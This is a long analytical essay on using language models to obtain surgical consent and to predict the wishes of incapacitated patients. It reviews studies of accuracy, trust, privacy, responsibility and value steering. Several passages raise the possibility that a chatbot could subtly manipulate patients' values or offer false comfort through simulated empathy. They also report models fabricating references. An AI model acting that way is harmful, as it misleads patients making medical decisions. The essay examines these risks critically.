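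The proposal is not meant to delegate the assessment of capacity or voluntariness to the app. Junior doctors do not normally assess these formally either. They assume that an adult has capacity, ask whether she is willing to proceed, and leave further assessment to the surgeon if there is doubt. The app would follow the same rule, but somebody has to notice the reason for doubt. A junior doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is drowsy or that her husband answers every question for her, while an app that exchanges text with her cannot detect either. The proposal therefore unintentionally gives the model part of the assessment, and the surgeon would have to notice what it missed during a short conversation on the day.

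The 2023 paper is less clear about authorisation. It discusses using language models "to obtain consent", and its definition of procedural consent includes the patient's communication of her decision, usually by signing a form. Yet Jane's doctor still confirms her consent in person. In their 2025 paper, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues clarify that they mean only partial delegation, and they note that on many philosophical accounts an AI cannot take consent at all, because it cannot bear moral responsibility. Clinicians would remain responsible for assessing capacity and voluntariness, making sure the information meets legal standards, and validating the consent. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) set much the same limit on delegation in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*.

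In the scenario that Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues showed to survey participants, the patient signs the consent form after using the app, and the surgeon checks it later. It would be safer for her to sign after speaking to the surgeon. Once she has signed, the surgeon's question can seem like a formality, and saying no means withdrawing consent she has already given.

### False and missing information

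*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT fabricated 37% of the references it gave in one study, though newer models do better. Allen and colleagues want formal tests of accuracy before any hospital uses such an app. They add that human doctors make mistakes too, and that the app leaves a transcript that others can check. This is an advantage over a junior doctor's spoken explanation, which nobody can check afterwards. But the transcript protects Jane only if someone who knows the operation reads it before her surgery.

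Omissions are harder to catch than errors. A conversation that follows the patient's questions may never cover a risk she has not heard of. In the demonstration, Jane complained that the chatbot had not told her about pain, and its opening explanation did not mention any. The printed list of risks also leaves out ectopic pregnancy, which a gynaecologist would expect to see there. This is a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb and a particular concern when a sterilisation fails.

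Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) suggest a remedy in *Augmenting research consent*, a paper about medical research. Developers could build the model into a platform with some fixed content, so that every participant sees all the essential information at least once and can ask the model for more detail. Retrieval from an approved database would help keep the answers accurate. The same arrangement would suit consent to surgery, and would have covered both gaps in Jane's explanation.

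A patient may also want to know her own risk rather than the average. Allen and colleagues hope a model could adjust the figures for her age and other illnesses. Koliou and colleagues are rightly stricter and would have a separate, validated prediction model calculate the risk and let the language model explain it, because a language model asked for a probability may simply produce a plausible number.

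### Trusting an app and trusting a person

Allen and colleagues treat trust mostly as something researchers still have to measure. They do not know whether patients will accept the app, but they think consistent information could strengthen trust over time, and they note that current models can sound strikingly empathetic. Sassi, Hahn and colleagues (2024) object in their commentary *Beyond algorithmic trust* that this view seriously underestimates the interpersonal side of trust.

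Patients can rely on an app to be accurate, much as they rely on a thermometer. But a patient who trusts her surgeon usually also expects the surgeon to care what happens to her and to be there if something goes wrong. Making an app more accurate would not meet those expectations.

The objection is weaker when the app replaces a junior doctor whom the patient has just met and may never see again. Jane's most important relationship is with the surgeon, and the app leaves that in place. The app would do more damage if hospitals used it to justify shortening the surgeon's part as well. The public seems to feel something similar, since most participants in the survey by Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues judged consent through the app to be valid but were less satisfied with it.

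Making the app sound warmer might increase trust for the wrong reason. In *Simulated empathy in surgical informed consent*, Rudra and colleagues (2025) ask whether a chatbot that appears to sympathise could give patients false comfort or subtly manipulate their decisions. They suggest that a model could instead flag when a patient's emotional state calls for a human, which seems a better use. An app can still be polite and patient without claiming to know how a frightened person feels.

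### Privacy, and consent without reading

The paper's reply on privacy is that hospitals already hold sensitive electronic records under strict rules, and that transcripts should meet the same standard. This is not quite enough, because a transcript contains much more than an ordinary note. A junior doctor might write "risks discussed, happy to proceed". Jane's transcript would show that she feared upsetting her partner and that she asked the chatbot to keep the operation off her medical records, which it refused to do. Before patients start, the app should therefore tell them who will read the conversation and offer them a person to talk to about anything they would rather not type.

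The same permanence makes it harder to detect an inattentive patient. People routinely scroll through digital terms to reach the button at the end, and Jane could do the same with the app. Allen and colleagues suggest simpler answers and built-in attention checks. Research cited in the 2025 survey paper suggests that fewer than half of patients read the consent forms they receive, so the present standard is low. But a junior doctor can at least see a blank expression, whereas a patient who taps through an app alone leaves a record that looks thorough. Asking Jane to explain in her own words what "permanent" means for her would reveal more than a tick box, and the surgeon could then begin with her answer.

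### Responsibility when the delegate is software

Under guidance from the UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, a surgeon who delegates consent remains responsible for making sure that the patient has the information she needs and has agreed. The delegate also has duties, such as asking for help when the task is beyond them. Allen and colleagues accept that a language model could not judge its own abilities in this way or answer for its mistakes. They would keep ultimate responsibility with the surgeon, require hospitals to have a way of validating the consent, and make developers share liability for harm caused by software faults. They think delegation to a model is unlikely to be acceptable where courts do not allow delegation even to a qualified colleague.

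This arrangement keeps the surgeon responsible for consent, but makes that responsibility hard to fulfil. She is already responsible for conversations that junior doctors have without her, but she can ask a junior doctor how the conversation went, notice hesitation and correct a bad habit. With the app, she has only a transcript, possibly covering two weeks. The paper acknowledges that reviewing transcripts might take surgeons longer than the current practice. If it did, surgeons would be under pressure to skim, and the arrangement would lose much of its protection.

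### The doctor-patient relationship

Hildebrand (2025), in *On the risks of depersonalizing consent and the safe implementation of LLMs*, lists what patients lose when no trained professional takes part. A conscientious clinician can respond to pressure from relatives, adapt to an unusual situation and offer real empathy. Hildebrand also expects a dehumanised process to harm health professionals themselves.

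Allen, Levy and Wilkinson reply that an app could improve the time patients and doctors spend together. If the software covers the standard risks and alternatives, the doctor can use the appointment to discuss the patient's values, look for signs of pressure and address the concerns in the report. Some patients may also be more open with software. Many hold back questions they think are trivial because they do not want to waste the doctor's time, and a few may find it easier to refuse an operation when nobody is there waiting for them to sign a form.

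All this depends on hospitals letting surgeons spend the saved time with patients. A hospital with a long waiting list could use that time to book more operations instead. The reply works only if the surgeon's appointment has a protected minimum length.

The same paper considers whether doctors and patients would lose skills they no longer practise, and compares this worry to Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would weaken people's memories. Writing proved well worth the loss, and the paper suggests the same could be true here. The comparison is less reassuring for junior doctors, who become senior doctors partly by having difficult conversations with patients. They need better teaching and supervision, and an app that took over this work would leave fewer conversations to supervise.

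### Compared with whom?

In most of these replies, Allen and colleagues argue that the problem also exists with junior doctors. They conclude that the objections do not justify rejecting language models out of hand. Where it is acceptable to delegate to a junior doctor, they think delegating to a model would likely be better. If evidence confirmed this, doctors might even have a duty to use the model.

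The comparison is fair in that few patients get an unhurried surgeon, but hospitals have other choices. They could train junior doctors properly, obtain consent a week earlier, or give patients a good interactive guide whose fixed, approved content rules out made-up answers. They could also keep the junior doctor and add the app, so that Jane would read and ask questions at home and then talk to someone who could see her face. Replacing the junior doctor is justified only if the app alone is better than these alternatives, and the poor quality of present practice is not evidence that it is.

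### Steering values while they form

So far the model has only explained an operation that Jane had already chosen. Allen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether models could also help with the discussion of values and options that comes before that choice. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson take up that idea, starting from the view that people never make serious decisions entirely alone. Someone buying a house consults relatives, websites and a lawyer, and a patient likewise needs what they call scaffolding, which is support in understanding her options and working out what her values imply. A model could provide some of this support by helping her make a vague value, such as wanting to stay independent, precise enough to guide a choice.

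They then raise a difficulty for their own proposal. The model might push patients towards particular values, or settle an uncertainty before the patient has had time to think it through. They explain this using the idea of formative autonomy from Raskoff's *Nudges and hard choices* (2022). Influence is fairly harmless when it helps someone do what she already wants. Raskoff's example is a clinic that automatically books a necessary follow-up appointment, which the patient can cancel. In other cases, a person has no settled preference and forms one by making the choice.

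A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery and regular monitoring. He has probably never had to weigh a small reduction in his risk of dying against a substantial risk of incontinence. If an app asks how many months of life he would give up to stay continent, the question already suggests that he should treat the decision as a trade. If it begins with several questions about his fear of cancer, he may give survival more weight than he otherwise would. The app would not have misreported his values, because he had not yet formed them, but he might leave with clear, sincere preferences that a different order of questions would have reversed.

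Allen, Levy and Wilkinson would have the app offer several ways of weighing values, ask patients to explain their reasoning and give them time to reflect. They also point out that doctors influence patients too, since they have to present information in some order. They call for disclosure of commercial ties and independent audits because app makers, like doctors, could have financial reasons for preferring surgery. They argue that a model's influence is easier to examine than a doctor's. That is true of what the model writes, because auditors can read thousands of transcripts, but less true of why it writes it. Being able to examine this influence matters more for a model because a popular app could tilt decisions across a whole country rather than among one doctor's patients.

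Detecting such a tilt is difficult. If patients who use the app choose surgery less often than others, the app may have steered them, or they may have understood the risks better. The paper therefore proposes assessing the quality of decisions, for example whether choices match the values patients expressed earlier, whether they stay stable on reflection and whether patients can explain them. These measures could miss the problem, since someone whose values the app has shaped may hold them firmly and explain them well. Recording what patients care about before they open the app would help. Researchers could also ask patients the same questions in randomly varied orders. The order carries no information about the operation, so if it changed patients' choices, the app would be steering them.

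For consent to research, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues suggest that a model should be "no more or less persuasive" than human consent processes. This standard is rather loose, because doctors vary widely in how hard they push for consent.

There is some evidence that models have default leanings. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, and asked each to recommend treatment and rate its recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). With no patient preferences stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Basu then added patient preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged these values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu describes this as 3–7% of the largest possible shift, but the scale allows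 a shift of at most four points, which makes it 13–27%. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved in the expected direction only 62.5% of the time.

This was a small pilot in which each model answered each version once and rated its own answers, and developers have since released newer models. A modest shift may be right when the medical facts strongly favour one treatment. The models were also recommending treatments, which Consent-GPT is not meant to do. Still, hospitals that bought different software could expose their patients to different leanings, and patients could not rely on an app's claim to have considered their values.

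### A patient who can object

Unlike S, Jane can question the app, ask the surgeon about something that sounded odd, or refuse the operation. This protects her better against some mistakes than others. She knows her own wishes best, so if the app assumes she is certain about having no more children, she can correct it at once. She is much less able to notice that it has left out ectopic pregnancy, because she is using the app to learn about such things. She may not notice at all if the app steers her towards a choice. Fixed content and a clinician who knows the operation therefore have to protect her against omissions and steering.

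The P4's most important errors would be about the patient's wishes. These are the errors Jane is best protected against, but S has no protection from them. Only S's relatives can object for her, and they disagree. The evidence for a P4 therefore has to be stronger than the evidence for an app that explains an operation, even if both use the same underlying model.

Some patients fall between Jane and S because their capacity is partial or uncertain. Someone with early dementia, for example, may agree pleasantly with whatever she hears, even though she could in principle object. Koliou and colleagues call for additional safeguards when capacity is impaired, and warn against assuming that results from simulated consultations with ordinary adults will apply to these patients. A smooth conversation between such a patient and an app should count for very little until a clinician has talked with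 her in person.

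## Do models predict patients' choices better than relatives do?

S could not correct a P4 that was wrong about her, so the case for using one depends heavily on how often it would be right. Two of the several relevant tests compared a model with relatives, and the model did better in both. But no test used a model fine-tuned on one person's records, as the P4 proposal describes. The systems either learned from many people's survey answers or received one person's answers in the prompt.

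The scores also mean little without a baseline. If 90% of people would refuse a treatment, a rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual. A model that uses personal data has to beat such a rule before the data can be credited with improving its predictions.

### Resuscitation wishes in a Swiss survey

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to train and test three machine learning models, none of them a language model. Each predicted whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The simple model used demographic data, the clinical model used information that hospital records would probably contain, and the personalised model added richer information about each person's preferences.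 The researchers split the participants into five groups and tested each model on every group after training it on the other four, so that no model was tested on answers it had been trained on.

All three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did. The best score was 70.6%, slightly above the 68% that Shalowitz and colleagues found for surrogates in general. Starke and Jox, who had argued against the P4, were among the developers, which Earp and colleagues call ironic. Earp and colleagues also describe the system as a P4-like prototype. This overstates the resemblance, because the system learned from a population, and its own developers call it a patient preference predictor.

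The best model was only modestly more accurate than guessing that everyone wanted resuscitation. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) found that 58.6% of 1,430 respondents to the same Swiss survey wanted it. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reported 65.2% after weighting a similar sample to match the older population. The share among the 1,811 may differ a little, but the constant guess would probably have been right between 59% and 65% of the time, so the best model added roughly 5 to 12 percentage points.

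People's characteristics influence their answers. Vilpert and colleagues found that, other things being equal, women were 11 points less likely than men to want resuscitation, people over 75 were 20 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64, and people in Italian-speaking Switzerland were 25 points more likely than German speakers. But such differences improve a yes-or-no prediction only if they change the guess. If 70% of younger men and 55% of older men want resuscitation, the best guess is "yes" for both groups, so knowing a man's age doesn't improve the prediction. It would help only in groups where most people would refuse.

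Resuscitation is also an unusually open question. The survey asked about a cardiac arrest without describing the person's condition, and Vilpert and colleagues suspect that many respondents had their present good health in mind. Another question, closer to S's situation, asked respondents to imagine that an accident, stroke or heart attack had left them incapacitated and that doctors thought they were very unlikely to regain mental capacity. In that case, 92.2% would forgo life-prolonging treatment. The wording probably raised the figure, because the option to refuse treatment referred to measures that would only prolong "your life and suffering". Even so, always guessing refusal would be very hard to beat on this question, though it would be wrong about all of the 7.8% who wanted to be kept alive.

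A personalised model would have to find those people, which is hard even for a fairly accurate model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, both about people who want the treatment and about people who do not. Among 1,000 people like the Swiss respondents, 78 would want treatment, and the model would identify 62 of them. It would also wrongly pick out 184 of the 922 who would refuse, so only one in four of the people it picked out would want treatment. The 80% is hypothetical, but it is higher than most of the figures researchers have reported so far.

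### A model and relatives on the same choices

Thiha and colleagues (2026) compared a model's predictions with those of surrogates in 12 patient-surrogate pairs. The model predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices correctly and the surrogates 55.0%. With the model's help, surrogates reached 61.7%, 20 percentage points below the model alone.

This is the most favourable result for a model so far, and also one of the least certain. The percentages correspond to 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, five for each of the 12 patients. If the 60 choices were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 70% to 89% for the model and 42% to 67% for the unassisted surrogates. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But one patient's five answers tend to be related, so a single patient whose choices the model happened to predict well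 could account for five successes. With only 12 patients, the true uncertainty is considerably larger than these intervals indicate.

The surrogates also did worse than the 68% in the pooled studies. The choices may have been harder to predict, or these 12 surrogates may have happened to guess badly. Either would widen the gap between the surrogates and the model, and a larger study might well find a smaller gap.

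### Language models that read earlier answers

Other researchers have used few-shot prompting, giving a language model some of a person's choices and asking it to predict the rest. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each patient answered 48 questions, each a choice between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of the answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

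GPT-4 scored 53% with 5 earlier answers, hardly better than a coin flip, and 64% with 10. After that, more examples added little. A patient would therefore have to answer about ten well-designed questions before such a model was much use. That is a fairly small demand on someone preparing for incapacity, but S had not answered any such questions.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was about as accurate as surrogates. But no surrogates took part, so the comparison relies on figures from other studies, which involved real patients and different questions. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier presentation of the work, put typical caregivers' accuracy at 50% and concluded that GPT-4 surpassed them. The same GPT-4 score is therefore either higher than relatives' accuracy or about equal to it, depending on the estimate used for relatives.

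There is another reason for caution about the cancer result. A follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes the earlier data as homogeneous, meaning the synthetic patients had much the same preferences. GPT-4 could therefore do well by working out what patients in general wanted. The follow-up used 605 synthetic patients with varied preferences. Each chose six times between two donor kidneys, which differed in how long the kidney would work normally, how long it would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for it. GPT-4 predicted one choice from some of the others, and was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

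Those four extra choices raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. Much of the remaining accuracy may have little to do with the individual patient. For example, almost everyone prefers more years of normal kidney function. Testing GPT-4 without showing it any earlier choices would have shown how much of its accuracy comes from such shared preferences.

Synthetic patients also limit how well any predictor can do. Cheng and colleagues generated the kidney choices from a mixed logit model, in which every patient has her own weights for the features of each option. Adding up the weighted features gives each option a value, V, and the patient picks option A with probability

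P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If A is worth 2 units more than B to her, she picks A 88% of the time. If A is worth only half a unit more, she picks it 62% of the time, and even someone who knew her weights exactly could predict that choice correctly at most 62% of the time. This fits another finding from the cancer study, that GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more noticeably. This limit on accuracy also means that 80% could be close to the best possible score. Real patients are probably also hardest to predict on close decisions, which are the ones families most want help with.

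GPT-4's stated confidence averaged 75.6 out of 100 with one earlier choice and around 79 with three or five, very close to its accuracy. This is encouraging, since the P4 proposal calls for a model that states its confidence. Families would also need to know whether the model is right more often when it is more confident, which Cheng and colleagues say still needs work. The averages can't show this, because a model that gave every patient the same 79 would look equally good.

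The Singapore prototype was tested with real people. Its 86.7% agreement includes participants who changed their minds after seeing its advice, so a fairer figure is 75%, the share of recommendations (56 of 75) that matched their original choices. Sim and colleagues report each participant's results, which show that always guessing the majority's answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (71%). GPT-4o, which had each participant's goals, daily priorities and views on pain and cost, matched only three more. The majority guess has an unfair advantage because it uses the participants' own answers to find the majority, but the comparison still gives little sign that the personal information helped.

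In one scenario the prototype did worse than that guess. Participants imagined that aggressive chemotherapy had left them confined to bed and dependent on others. Twelve of the 15 refused resuscitation, but GPT-4o matched only eight of their choices, mostly because it recommended resuscitation for people who did not want it.

In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues wrote scenarios about 50 simulated patients who lacked capacity and needed an urgent decision, and gave each patient five profiles of values in various formats. Pre-trained language models recommended a treatment, and three experts scored the recommendations out of 5. The average score was 3.92 for being medically reasonable but 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. Short free-text accounts of the patient's values produced the highest scores, which suggests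 that a few paragraphs in someone's own words may be more useful to a model than a set of ratings. Because the patients were simulated, the experts could judge only whether a recommendation fitted a written profile, not whether a real patient would have agreed with it.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so their scores probably understate what current models could do with the same information.

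### What a long interview adds

P4 proponents cite simulations of 1,052 American adults that give some idea of how a newer model performs. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could read a two-hour interview with each person and predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The revised version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

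The model predicted 60.4% of the answers correctly from demographic details alone. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the demographic details added almost nothing. The interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

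The well-known 85% score is relative to people's own consistency. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the earlier version of the study scored about 70% on that scale with demographic details alone, and the interview simulations in the revised version score 87%. Always choosing the most common answer would score 75% without any information about the person. The rise from 85% to 87% is small for such a large change in models, although the two versions may not be strictly comparable. Better models may not help much without more information about the person.

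The study partly addresses the fear that a model will fall back on what is typical. With demographic details alone, the simulations agreed more often with a generic simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the real person (61%). With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. A modest amount of personal material was enough for most of the gain. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An interview of about 25 minutes might be nearly as useful as one of two hours, which matters for people who would never sit through the longer one.

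The highest score came from a model fine-tuned on other people's data. Park and colleagues trained an open model on the interviews and answers of some participants, then gave it the interviews and survey answers of participants it had not seen. It predicted 75.2% of their answers, up from 69.0% before the training. The same training with only demographic details reached 62.2%. A medical version would learn from many people how values relate to treatment choices, then receive S's own words in its prompt. It would therefore combine the PPP's survey with the P4's personal material.

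Park and colleagues' results were less encouraging when participants played games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews did not help predict these choices. No simulation that relied on prompting did better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, and the models tended to predict that people would maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act on it when something is at stake. Sharing money is very different from refusing a ventilator, but with a P4 there would be a similar gap between what a patient said about her values and what she would have done.

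### Choices that rest on mistakes, or change

All these tests treat a person's stated choice as the right answer, which is questionable when the choice depends on a mistake about the treatment. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive resuscitation outside a hospital survive to leave hospital. Only 9.3% of the respondents in Meier and colleagues' study chose the correct range for this survival rate, even though the range was as wide as 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for age, health and other characteristics.

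The mistake probably causes some of this difference. In *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, discussing expected outcomes with a doctor raised the share of hospital patients who declined resuscitation to about half, 1.37 times the 37.2% in the comparison group. The patients who had the discussion were also less uncertain about their decision.

A model trained on the Swiss survey would therefore learn to predict what people want when most of them overestimate their chances. It could score highly and still recommend resuscitation for a patient who would have refused it after a short conversation with a doctor. Relatives may share the patient's mistake, so the problem lies in the test as much as in the model. Researchers could reduce it by explaining the treatment and its likely results before participants answer.

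Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time. Sim and colleagues saw changes within a single workshop, where 9 of the 15 participants revised at least one of their settings as they worked through the scenarios. Participants changed their goals of care and their views on pain and cost, but hardly changed their everyday priorities. One participant cut her ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after imagining a long stay in a nursing home.

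How much this limits a predictor depends on why people change. Some changes are wavering. If a patient would say yes on a share q of the occasions when someone asked her, two of her answers match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Researchers often use the consistency of a patient's own answers as a benchmark for accuracy, but a model can exceed it. If a patient says yes to the same question nine times out of ten, two of her answers will match 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. If every patient wavered to the same degree and 70% of repeated answers matched, the best possible predictor would be right about 82% of the time.

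Other changes are lasting. A woman may want every treatment at 60 and very little at 75, after nursing her husband through dementia. If 30% of patients have changed their minds since they wrote the material a model learned from, a model that captured their old views perfectly would be right only 70% of the time. A relative who saw her last week might know about the change. Recent material would help the model, but most of an archive is old. Tests that collect the personal information and the choices on the same day miss these changes, so they probably make models look better than they would be in use.

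### Checking a prediction about someone who cannot answer

Nobody can ask S whether a prediction about her is right, and Earp and colleagues accept that this makes any method hard to validate. If the clinicians stop treatment and she dies, she can never confirm or deny that she wanted them to stop. If she recovers, her answer may not be the one she would have given before, because a serious illness can change what a person values. They point out that surrogates face the same difficulty, and that the lack of certainty is not a good reason to give up on patients' preferences. They want researchers to compare the available methods instead.

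Earp and colleagues mainly propose testing predictions with hypothetical scenarios, as researchers have done with surrogates. They would also include people who are close to losing capacity, and compare predictions based on their earlier records with the preferences they state shortly beforehand and, where possible, after recovery. This helps because imagining a stroke is different from having one, while a patient with early dementia or one awaiting major brain surgery is thinking about a real prospect. Studying these patients would be slower and more expensive than a survey, but much more informative.

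Testing only on patients who recover would be less satisfactory. A news report, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, describes a plan by a researcher, Ahmad, to check an AI's decisions against what recovered patients say they would have wanted. Moin, who is sceptical of the plan, told the reporter that preferences can change within days, and that some patients change theirs after life-saving treatment because they now know what to expect. A survivor who is glad to be alive may also misremember how she used to feel about ventilators.

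Patients' later answers are also a biased test of the predictions, because only survivors can give them. If doctors follow a prediction that a patient would refuse life support, she will usually die, and nobody will learn whether the prediction was wrong. If they follow a prediction that she would accept it, she may recover and confirm it. Fatal mistakes would therefore almost never appear in the results, and a hospital could use a bad model for years while the feedback from survivors looked excellent. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by recording the predictions and showing them to nobody until the patient had recovered or died. The predictions then couldn't affect who survived, although the family's decisions still would.

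### How accurate a model would have to be

In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that a P4 "would only have to be somewhat more accurate" than surrogates to be useful. Several critics thought this standard was too low. Ballantyne and Style replied that it left out the burdens of data security, regulation, and training clinicians, as well as the time patients would spend preparing their models. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a model used to question relatives' judgments, or to settle disputes between relatives, should demonstrably outperform those relatives.

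Earp and colleagues now concede that the case for a P4 would be strongest if it were much more accurate than surrogates, and that it is not obvious how accurate it must be to justify the cost. They give two arguments for a low threshold. The first is that so many patients lose capacity that even a small improvement could do a lot of good. The second is that companies will develop the underlying technology for other purposes, so a P4 would not need its own research programme. The second argument is only partly right, because general progress will make the software cheaper, but somebody would still have to test it on medical decisions and look after the data. The first argument also applies to harm, since a common error would affect many patients.

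Part of the disagreement disappears when the uses are considered separately. A patient with no relatives and no directive has no surrogate, so a model has to beat the PPP, or a prediction based on what most people in her condition would want, which is cheaper and needs no private data. The Swiss and Singapore results suggest that this may be harder than beating a surrogate.

When a patient has a relative to consult, much depends on what happens when the relative and the model disagree. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a model 70% on yes-or-no questions, and that their mistakes are independent. They would agree in 57% of cases and be right in 83% of those, which would reassure the family. In the other 43% of cases, the model would be right 52% of the time and the surrogate 48%, so the family would learn almost nothing about who was right. If the model were right 82% of the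 time overall, it would be right in 68% of the disagreements. These figures support the point Biller-Andorno and colleagues make about disputes. A model that is slightly better than relatives can support their judgment, but it gives very little reason to overrule it. Real mistakes also tend to overlap, since a patient who hid her views from her family may have hidden them in her emails too. Agreement would then be less reassuring than these figures suggest.

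The decision also has to be one that clinicians face. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that predictors must be clinically relevant as well as feasible and ethical. Its example is neurological intensive care, where decisions about severe brain injuries are often urgent. A high score on a general question about resuscitation would be weak evidence that a model could help there.

Finally, accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, which few people would accept. Let a be the harm of treating someone who would have refused, and b the harm of withholding treatment from someone who would have wanted it. If p is the probability that the patient wants treatment, giving it does less expected harm when

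p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly letting S die is four times as bad as wrongly keeping her alive, her family should continue the feeding whenever the chance that she would want it is above 20%, even if she probably would have refused. Someone who dreaded being kept alive more than dying too soon would set the threshold well above 50%. Choosing the threshold is a value judgment that ideally the patient would have made herself. To use it, a family needs a trustworthy probability more than a yes or no. For the probability to be trustworthy, about one in five of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% chance of wanting treatment should want it.

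This can make a model useful even when it is less accurate than always guessing the same answer. Suppose S had the same 7.8% chance of wanting to be kept alive as the Swiss respondents, who were all much older than she is. With a threshold of 20%, her family should stop the feeding. If the model that was right 80% of the time then predicted that she would want to be kept alive, that chance would rise to about 25%, and they should continue. The model would still probably be wrong about her. Predicting refusal for everyone would be right more often, but it could never change her family's decision.

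## Do conversational models inform patients well enough for consent?

Jane, who wants a tubal ligation, could be pleased with an app's explanation without realising that the operation is permanent. She could also understand the explanation fully but agree only because her partner insists. Satisfaction, understanding and valid consent therefore each need separate evidence. Most studies so far have measured how patients feel or what experts think of the text, and few have tested what patients understood.

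### What the British public thinks

In a 2025 survey, Allen and colleagues asked 376 British adults to read about Robin, a patient about to have keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. Everyone read the same GPT-4-written conversation about the operation. The researchers told some participants that Robin had talked with the surgeon, others that Robin had talked with a junior doctor, and the rest that Robin had used an app called Consent-GPT. The conversation with either doctor took ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while Robin could use the app at any time in the two weeks before.

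Of those who read about the app, 87.6% agreed that Robin's consent was valid, compared with 96.2% for the junior doctor and 97.6% for the surgeon. A poster by Allen and colleagues reports lower figures from a separate survey of 269 people, 80.6% for the app and 95.6% for the junior doctor. In both surveys, a large majority judged consent through the app valid, though a smaller one than for the junior doctor.

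The gap in satisfaction was much wider. Only 59.5% would have been satisfied with the app in Robin's place, compared with 93.1% for the junior doctor and 96.8% for the surgeon. The paper contrasts the 35.5% who were dissatisfied with the app with 2.3% for the junior doctor, but the 2.3% counts only people who strongly disagreed that the process was satisfactory. The matching figure for the app is 17.4%, more than seven times as high.

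Participants also imagined that Robin suffered a known complication although the surgeon had operated carefully, and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that Robin would be justified in suing the hospital. If Robin had heard about the complication beforehand, the median rating was 20 for the app and 10 for either doctor. If Robin had not, it was 81 for the app, 71 for the junior doctor and 75 for the surgeon. Participants were slightly more willing to blame the hospital when it had used an app, but whether Robin had been warned mattered far more.

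None of this shows whether an app would inform Robin well, because the researchers gave every group the same explanation. The validity ratings are also weak evidence that participants thought Robin was well informed. Allen and colleagues cite earlier research by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, which found that laypeople often care more about whether someone is able to decide for themselves than about whether they are well informed when they do. The survey is better evidence about acceptance, but half the participants were 32 or younger, and all of them were imagining an app they had never used.

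### Calmer patients and shorter consultations

The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes a randomised trial at Fudan University's cancer centre in Shanghai, whose results came out in February 2026. The patients were men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer who were about to have the prostate removed. Before surgery, 138 of them received a language model's answers to questions they had raised, and 130 received the usual communication. The researchers randomised by hospital room, which made men in different groups less likely to discuss what they had been told, but also made the results somewhat less certain than randomising the 268 men individually would have.

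Afterwards the median anxiety score was 3.5 in the model group and 6.5 in the other group, on a scale from 0 to 21 where scores below 5 usually count as minimal anxiety. Doctors talked with each patient for an average of 10.8 minutes in the model group and 19.4 minutes in the other. They rated their workload at 37 out of 100 for the model group and 54 for the other. The patients knew whether they had used the model, but the doctors did not.

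According to the trial's registry entry, Fudan University's *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)*, researchers verified every answer before a patient saw it, and the surgical team still held the usual consultation and obtained consent. The trial therefore tested verified answers followed by a conversation with a surgeon, not the model alone.

Checking the answers also takes time. Patients asked about 13 questions each, and the consultations were 8.6 minutes shorter. Unless the 10.8 minutes already include checking, it cancels out the time saved if it takes more than about 40 seconds per answer. The researchers want to reduce manual review by sending unsuitable questions straight to doctors.

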